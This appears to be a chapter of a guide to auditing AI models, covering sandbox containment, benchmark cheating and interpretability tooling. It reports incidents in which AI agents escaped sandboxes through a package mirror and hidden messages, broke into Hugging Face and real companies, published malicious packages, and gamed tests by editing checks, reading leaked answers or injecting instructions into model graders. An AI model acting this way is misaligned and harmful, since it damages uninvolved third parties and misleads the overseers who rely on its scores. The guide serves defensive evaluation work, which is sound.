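A list of allowed hosts can permit more than the evaluator intended, because one host may hold many kinds of material. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, used AISI's benchmark software to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the firm's list blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for package maintenance. Kimi K3 copied the benchmark's repository from GitHub and read the answers. GitHub also accepts uploads, so an agent with a login could use it to send data out. A proxy can refuse uploads only if the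 evaluator sets it up to decrypt traffic and read each request.

A package mirror offers the agent much less than GitHub does. But many mirrors fetch a package from the public site when someone first asks for it, so the mirror has its own internet connection. A flaw in the mirror's software can then let agents reach the internet. If agents can also write to the mirror, agents in separate tests can use it to exchange messages. Both happened at OpenAI. An evaluator can prevent both by loading the mirror with a fixed set of packages, disconnecting it from the internet and making it read-only.

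### Tools that run on the provider's servers

A sandbox's network rules apply only to traffic that passes through the sandbox. Many companies that offer models through an API also offer tools, such as web search, that run on their own servers. When a model uses web search, the company's server contacts the website and returns the result to the model. This request bypasses the sandbox, so the sandbox's firewall can't block it and its logs don't record it. An evaluator who disconnects the sandbox could therefore report in good faith that a test was offline even though the model was still getting information from the web.

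A model with web search might find a benchmark's published answers, and one with other tools might affect real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, the link-shortening case suggests that restricting a tool is a poor substitute for restricting the network.

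Evaluators usually turn provider-run tools on or off in the request that the runner sends to the model, so that is where to check. The audited model in the invented audit runs on the evaluator's own server and has no such tools. But the evaluator might use a commercial model for comparison or as a grader, and that model could have web search turned on. Tools whose code runs in the runner use the runner's network connection instead of the sandbox's.

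### OpenAI's package service and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI intended to keep its models off the internet during the tests that led to a break-in at Hugging Face. The models ran in isolated containers and got software from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. The tests, called ExploitGym, measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

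| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run can't open the online files its task requires. It tries and fails to get out through Artifactory, but leaves a file there. |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
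| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service and resumes cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
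| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the Hugging Face incident. |

Artifactory was a weak boundary because the sandboxes could contact it and it could contact the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to make it forward requests they couldn't send themselves. They didn't need a flaw to leave each other messages on it, because OpenAI had given many separate jobs the same login, which let them write files.

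In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the sandboxes could still reach a service with an internet connection, and agents found another way out within two days of the rebuild. They could also still create folders, so they put messages in the folder names. OpenAI's web cache, a separate service that let some jobs read web content, had a similar weakness. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated job had used it to post files to Hugging Face.

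The agents were mostly looking for answers to their tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The model behind most of the activity had also been in training while the earlier message board and internet route were open. OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to use. The model may therefore have learned in one poorly isolated environment what to try in the next, and an outside auditor would have had no way of knowing this.

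OpenAI had several chances to detect the problem earlier. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face and 22 days before the alert that stopped the tests. The staff who responded to it already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand this in early July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that system after studying this incident, so it may do less well on a new kind of attack.

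The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company to store stolen material. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

Irregular ran capture-the-flag tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were supposed to be offline, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, so the models could reach it without breaking through any barrier.

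Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It reports three incidents, spread over six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs:

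| Claude model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. |
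| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. |

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other cases as severe. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. By the time Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected companies, and neither had detected the activity. Live monitoring might have caught the attacks, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

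OpenAI's model made the same kind of mistake as Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) reports that a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and that the model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company after the evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Far less is known about that case because, as ComplexDiscovery notes, Meta has not published a full incident report.

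Anthropic has changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

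A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed. But the rerun experiments suggest that even a correct prompt would not have reliably stopped Mythos 5.

### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the tests that led to its own incident in July 2026. It was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. The agents could use the internet to download tools. OpenAI says that the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but that it didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

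AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The 19 actions weren't independent, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

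That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on a person being careful.

Agents in separate runs also found each other's work. One publicly posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left on GitHub. AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines, but they had open internet access and could leave messages for each other on any public website.

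The internet connection worked as AISI had intended, but the control over how agents used it failed. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox before reaching the internet.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

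AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is about 1 in 12. The six runs Anthropic first reported, out of 141,006, are about 1 in 23,500. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems and AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the risk depends heavily on the model and the test. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

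### The dispute over internet access

AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. An agent that can't download tools or look up documentation may do worse in a test than it would if a criminal used it. Developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. AISI says this trade-off was acceptable for earlier models, and that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

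The argument for containment is that open network access puts the risk on people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic notes that evaluators test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do, which also makes it hard to predict what a model will do with a network connection. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab says that developers who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should expect some actions outside the intended scope. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

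Internet access can also make a test less accurate. Kimi K3 used it to read the answers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for the same purpose. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of the skill the test was supposed to measure.

Later experiments weaken one possible defence of open access, that a simulation would have missed the behaviour AISI discovered because a model may act differently when it thinks nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. In a separate Anthropic simulation based on Mythos 5's incident at Irregular, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about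 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

But those researchers already knew what to look for. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, and Anthropic is cautious about how well its simulations predict real-world behaviour. Simulations may therefore be more useful for studying a known problem than for finding a new one.

Closed networks seem right for most audits. An evaluator can install tools and save copies of documentation in advance, which recovers much of the lost realism without endangering anyone. Some tasks, such as finding current information, need the live web. For those, the evaluator should have to justify each connection, and someone should watch the test while it runs.

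### What the organisations changed

All three organisations have moved towards tighter network controls. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began and now requires virtual machines for high-risk work. It also bars high-risk jobs from accessing the internet, even indirectly through another service, except for a cache that specific jobs need. Two independent sets of controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, enforce these limits. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a stricter rule than the one they applied on 27 June.

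AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. It already used such network controls in its other evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

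Anthropic tightened its own tests further in October 2026, after finding the unintended actions on real websites described above. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considered those actions significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, so it was evidently willing to give up some realism to prevent even fairly minor harm.

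Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the Irregular incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A firewall that blocks traffic by destination can't make this mistake because it doesn't take the model's reasoning into account.

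### Checks before the invented audit begins

The invented audit uses three machines, and none of them needs open internet access once the files and software are in place:

| Machine | What it may contact |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Nothing. It only accepts commands from the runner. |
| Model server | Nothing. It only answers requests from the runner. |
| Runner | The sandbox, the model server and, if the audit uses a commercial model as a grader, that provider's API. |

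The evaluator should enforce these limits with a firewall that the three machines can't change, such as one in the cloud provider's settings. An agent that took over the sandbox would then still be unable to open a connection. Before the first real run, the evaluator can make six checks:

1. Try to get out. From inside the sandbox, try to contact a web server that the evaluator owns, both by name and by numerical address. Then try the runner, the model server and the cloud provider's internal services. Every attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log. Repeat the test from the model server, which may be running the developer's custom code.
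2. Look for other routes. Read the runner's requests to any commercial model and turn off web search and similar tools. Find out whether any tool in the runner fetches web pages for the agent.
3. Solve the tasks. Run a known solution to each one inside the closed sandbox. Repair or remove any task that fails, because the cases at OpenAI and AISI both suggest that agents are more likely to go out of bounds when they can't find a permitted solution.
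4. Check the names. Make sure that no fictional company or website shares its name with a real one. Names ending in `.test` or `.example` are safe because no real website can use them, but they may reveal to the model that the target is fictional. Registering a realistic domain avoids this.
5. State the limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends wording such as "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the first sentence still tells the model what to do, while the second gives it a reason to think that a real website is simulated.
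6. Choose someone who can stop the test. That person should receive the firewall's alerts and be able to end a run without asking permission. An unexpected connection should end the run first and start the investigation second.

The evaluator should make the first check with the exact settings of the real test and repeat it whenever those settings change, since a task's own configuration can allow network access. Anthropic also advises evaluators to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A small evaluator may have time for only a few such attempts, which could miss a flaw that an agent would find over thousands of runs.

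If the agents need software during a test, the evaluator can add a read-only package mirror with no internet connection. If they need to read web pages, a small server can supply saved copies. The evaluator should start a new instance of that server for each run, so that one agent can't leave messages for the next.

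## Protecting scores from the output being scored

The agents in the invented audit now work in a closed sandbox, so their commands shouldn't reach anyone else's computer. Their scores can still be wrong, because a model can sometimes get a good score without doing the task.

### How an agent can pass without doing the task

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that calculates shipping costs. The scorer runs ten tests, each of which checks the cost of one parcel. An agent that hasn't fixed the bug could still pass in several ways:

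- It changes the tests, or the script that reports their results.
- It finds the answer in a file that the benchmark's developers forgot to remove.
- It finds the published fix online.
- It writes code that returns the ten expected costs without calculating them.
- If a language model grades the work, it writes a summary that convinces the grader the bug is gone.

A closed network prevents the online search, but the agent can do everything else without leaving the sandbox.

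*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for CAISI by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It describes two kinds: "solution contamination", where the agent gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", where the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task. An agent can do either without knowing that it is breaking a rule. If it reads the published fix for a bug in good faith, its score is still no evidence that it can fix bugs.

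Evaluators had seen both kinds before. CAISI's *Background* to the post notes that in January 2025 METR reported models modifying tests and scoring code, often successfully. Another evaluator, Scale AI, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

### Cheating in CAISI's transcripts

In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three language models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag. Each model rated its confidence in a detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

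| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Read a newer version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
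| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploit a particular flaw in a server | Overloaded the server instead | 4.8% |

These are shares of all runs, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds. Counting the invalid passes as failures would lower the average success rate on CVE-Bench by 4.8 percentage points, enough to matter in a close comparison.

A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on one model. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found five cases of code written to suit the tests. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini and together raised its score by one point.

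Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a hidden string on Cybench, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

Closing the network would have prevented the online searches, but not every leak. CAISI's agents also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file in the test environment. On SWE-bench Verified, other users discovered that the software's saved history contained later fixes. Poolside, which develops coding models, removed a similar history from its own tasks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that reviewers then found other kinds of cheating, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

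### Cheating attempts in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating attempted it in capture-the-flag tests, which set rules for how a model may find the hidden string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
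| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are much higher than CAISI's partly because they include attempts that failed. An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, common methods of cheating included searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

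The attempts had no known effect on AISI's published scores. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated the results. It can't rule out such cheating, and the extra checking delays results.

Asking the models about their behaviour was a poor substitute for this review, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no more useful. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing.

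The most serious attempt came during a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### Three ways to count an invalid pass

Suppose a model passes 48 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer finds that 8 of the passes are invalid. Counting those 8 as failures lowers the score from 48% to 40%. Dropping the 8 tasks instead gives a score of 40 out of 92, or about 43%.

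Each choice involves an assumption. Counting an invalid pass as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Dropping the task assumes the remaining ones are a fair sample, but agents may be most likely to cheat on the hardest tasks. Leaving the score at 48% treats finding a loophole as the skill the test was supposed to measure. Counting invalid passes as failures is usually the safest choice for a headline score, since it credits the model only with what it was shown to do. But if the audit is meant to detect a dangerous ability, a low score could be falsely reassuring, so the evaluator should close the loophole and repeat those tasks.

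In June 2026, this choice made an enormous difference to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same runs:

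| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

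METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but did not publish the rate. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks may also have influenced how often the model cheated.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI. That conclusion may be right, but because of the cheating, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own results for an independent evaluation.

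### When a language model is the grader

An agent's explanation can persuade a model grader, unlike a simple string check.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how an agent's written reasoning affects its grade, based on 800 transcripts of agents using websites. A language model rewrote the reasoning while the actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the new text. Nine graders scored both versions. When the new text described progress that the agent hadn't made, the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed rose by 20–30 percentage points. The increase was about 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Changing only the style of the reasoning typically added 5–10 points.

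Graded text can also contain instructions to the grader, a form of prompt injection. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (2026), such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across five graders and four datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted two of the three methods more than 90% of the time but was vulnerable to the third. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a better result, with one grader rejecting over 90% of manipulative answers. But its tests replaced each student's answer with fixed text, which is probably easier to reject than an attack adapted to the grader.

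Newer graders can use tools to check the work themselves, but they can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four such graders a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the graders' correct verdicts. When the two Claude graders accepted the false verdict, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert.

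In the main experiment, the note was part of the grader's instructions, which an audited model can't normally write. The note had roughly half the effect when it was placed inside the transcript, where the model's text would appear. On four of the five datasets, it was more effective at making graders fail good work than at making them pass bad work.

### Mistakes without manipulation

All these experiments used text designed to mislead, and ordinary messages from agents may do less harm. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three graders code changes with and without the agent's final message, and the message made no detectable difference to how often they accepted failed work. But Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that graders of customer-service conversations relied on confident closing language. The results may differ because code gives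 a grader something to examine besides the agent's claims.

Even without the messages, Li's graders made many mistakes. They judged code changes from 35 agents on up to 250 bugs each, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the tests. For a typical agent, two of the graders each accepted about 66% of the changes that failed the tests. The third, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 40% of the failed changes and rejected 22% of those that passed.

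Suppose a model fixes 50 of 100 bugs. A grader with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would accept about 39 of the 50 successful fixes and 20 of the 50 failed ones, for a reported score of 59%.

To correct for the grader's errors, an evaluator needs to check a sample of the audited model's own results, because error rates measured on one model don't reliably apply to another. The graders accepted more failed work from more capable agents. When Li used the error rates for an older version to correct the score of a newer one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

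### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | What it can prevent or catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring in a fresh environment | Changes to the tests or scoring script | Work that suits the tests without doing the task |
| Hidden tests | Code written to match the visible tests | Leaked answers and faults in the hidden tests |
| Structured fields for the grader | Persuasive text outside those fields | Misleading text inside them |
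| Several graders | One grader's occasional mistakes | Mistakes that the graders share |
| Human review | Shortcuts that nobody anticipated | Cheating in transcripts that nobody reads |
| Checks that tasks are solvable | Tasks that are broken or impossible | Shortcuts in tasks that work properly |

To score the shipping-cost task in a fresh environment, the runner copies out only the program file that the agent had to repair. It then starts a new sandbox with the original tests, adds the file and runs the tests. This discards any other changes the agent made.

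The agent's code still runs during scoring, so the new sandbox needs the same isolation as the old one. It's also safer to keep the expected answers outside the sandbox, which can calculate the ten costs and send them to a separate program for comparison. Some tasks don't allow a clean restart, such as those whose result is the state of a running server.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests using hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones. If the visible tests check the costs for ten parcels, code that just returns those ten costs would fail a hidden test on an eleventh. But an agent that gets detailed feedback on repeated submissions can learn about the hidden tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this with its intermediate submissions in METR's evaluation. The evaluator can limit the number of submissions and withhold feedback until the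 end.

Tests can also fail correct work. Li had a separate model review 175 changes that had failed the tests but that most graders had accepted. Even when the model was given the official fix to compare against, its verdict differed from the test result in 23% of cases. The model could be wrong too, but such differences are common enough that an evaluator should review some failures as well as passes.

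For a model grader, structured fields might contain the final answer, the list of changed files and the test output that the runner recorded. The evaluator leaves out the agent's account of its own work and tells the grader to treat every field as evidence, never as instructions. This gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the grader, but it also removes useful context. In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agent's reasoning lowered the share of real successes that one grader recognised by up to 13 percentage points. Graders can also be wrong when their input is narrow. Li's graders made their mistakes when they saw only the bug report and the code.

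Adding graders helps when their mistakes differ. On customer-service conversations, Li found that requiring three of four graders to agree brought the comparison between two agents close to the true result. On code, a majority of three graders was no more accurate on average than a single grader, because they tended to err in the same direction. Repeated votes from one model have a similar limit. For two graders in *Gaming the Judge*, increasing the number of votes to 32 removed only 8–12 points of the error that false progress reports had caused.

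The evaluator has already checked each task with a known solution. As a second check, the evaluator can submit an empty solution. If a task accepts it, the scorer is faulty. Evaluators can also include a few deliberately impossible tasks, where any pass is invalid. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and CAISI notes that some leading models cheated on most of them. The attempted break-in at AISI is a reason to use such tasks only in a well-isolated sandbox.

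Clear rules can prevent some cheating. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench instructions hadn't told models to use the specified flaw, so it added that rule and warned that any other method would count as a failure. However, evaluators have to enforce such rules, or the evaluation will favour models that ignore them.

### Scoring the same work twice

An evaluator who saves each agent's files can score them again later. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models on 108 professional tasks. Each model had 15 to 24 recorded passes, and 2 to 9 of these failed when rescored with the benchmark's own scorer. One or two recorded failures per model became passes. The team couldn't rescore 11 of the tasks.

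The researchers also checked whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether it had reported its success truthfully and whether it got similar scores in five further runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (23%) met all these conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 did (42%).

Most of the other passes may not have involved cheating. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was that an agent passed in some runs and failed in others, so a single pass, even a genuine one, can be poor evidence that the model will succeed again.

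### How many transcripts to review

Suppose an audit produces thousands of passes, of which 5% are invalid, and a reviewer reads 60 at random. Each has a 0.95 chance of being valid, so the chance that all 60 are valid is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. The review therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid pass.

The same review is much weaker against rare cheating:

| Invalid passes | Chance that a review of 60 finds at least one |
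|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 11% |

If only 1% of passes are invalid, the reviewer would have to read about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding an invalid one. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every invalid pass. If the reviewer missed half of them, the 95% in the first row would fall to about 78%. The figures also assume that the transcripts are accurate, and an intruder who could alter the logs could make them inaccurate.

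One invalid pass shows a problem but gives little indication of its size, so the evaluator should look for the same shortcut in every run. This includes runs by other models, because several models exploited the same loopholes in CAISI's tests.

Automated reviewers make it practical to review transcripts in large audits. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results and then refined the instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable. But an automated reviewer is itself a model, so misleading text from the audited model could affect it too. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

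The invented audit has only 100 tasks. If the model passes 48, the evaluator can read all 48 passing transcripts, which is better than sampling them, and some of the failures. The published report should include the score before and after removing invalid passes, how the evaluator counted those passes, how many transcripts people read, and how they chose which ones to read.

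## Running interpretability tools and testing their results

Transcripts reveal little about behaviour that none of the tasks triggered. The hypothetical audit therefore also includes an interpretability study, in which the evaluator searches the model's activations for evidence that doesn't appear in its answers. This means running the developer's files again, with more of the evaluator's own software attached. The study's results can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with anything.

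### How a white-box study works

A typical study has five steps:

1. Load the weights, along with the code that defines the model's architecture.
2. Attach hooks. A hook is a small function that the machine-learning framework calls whenever a chosen layer of the model finishes its calculation. The hook copies that layer's activations.
3. Run a set of prompts through the model and save the copies.
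4. Apply a tool that looks for patterns in them, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder.
5. Read the results, usually in a notebook (a document where a researcher runs code and sees the output beside it), or have another model put them into words.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. If a layer produced only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the weights were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, the score would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) told models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave them true or false statements, and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. They then treated a high score on other text as a possible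 sign of deception.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns, without labels, to describe each list of activations as a mixture of a few "features", from which it can roughly rebuild the original numbers. A layer that produces 8,000 numbers per token might be described with 100,000 features, only a few dozen of them active on any one token. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as legal language, but the autoencoder doesn't name them, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. People can't check millions of features by hand, so another model often makes this guess. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write these explanations and score them.

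Newer tools turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes tools built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short written explanation, and the other learns to turn the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards explanations that let the second copy rebuild the original activation accurately. The finished tools captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. But training doesn't check whether the explanations are true, and some are false.

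### What these tools expose

Hooks run in the same process as the model. If that process also runs the developer's custom Python code, Python doesn't isolate that code from the researcher's work, so the code can read the researcher's files and change activations before the researcher saves them. A notebook on a shared GPU server adds to the risk, because one process may stay open for days with the researcher's logins in it. The sandbox from the agent tests doesn't cover this process.

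The tools are often downloads too. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of auditing tools, used sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had published for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) announced an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, with the trained files on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub. An evaluator should treat such files like any other untrusted artifact.

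Most probes and autoencoders are a few arrays of numbers, so the safetensors format suits them well. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tool, for example, consists of one table of numbers per layer. If the publisher offers only a pickle file, the evaluator can convert it on a disposable machine or train a new probe. A natural language autoencoder takes more work to check because it contains two language models, each with its own files.

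### Collecting on one machine and analysing on another

The evaluator can do most of the study on a machine that doesn't run the developer's code. A collection machine loads the model, runs the prompts and writes the activations to a safetensors file. A second machine fetches the file and analyses it without loading the model.

In the invented audit, the model server can do the collecting. It needs a GPU, which rules out the strongest sandboxes, but it has no credentials and can't open network connections. The evaluator has to change the firewall to let the analysis machine fetch files from the server, and should keep blocking connections in the other direction.

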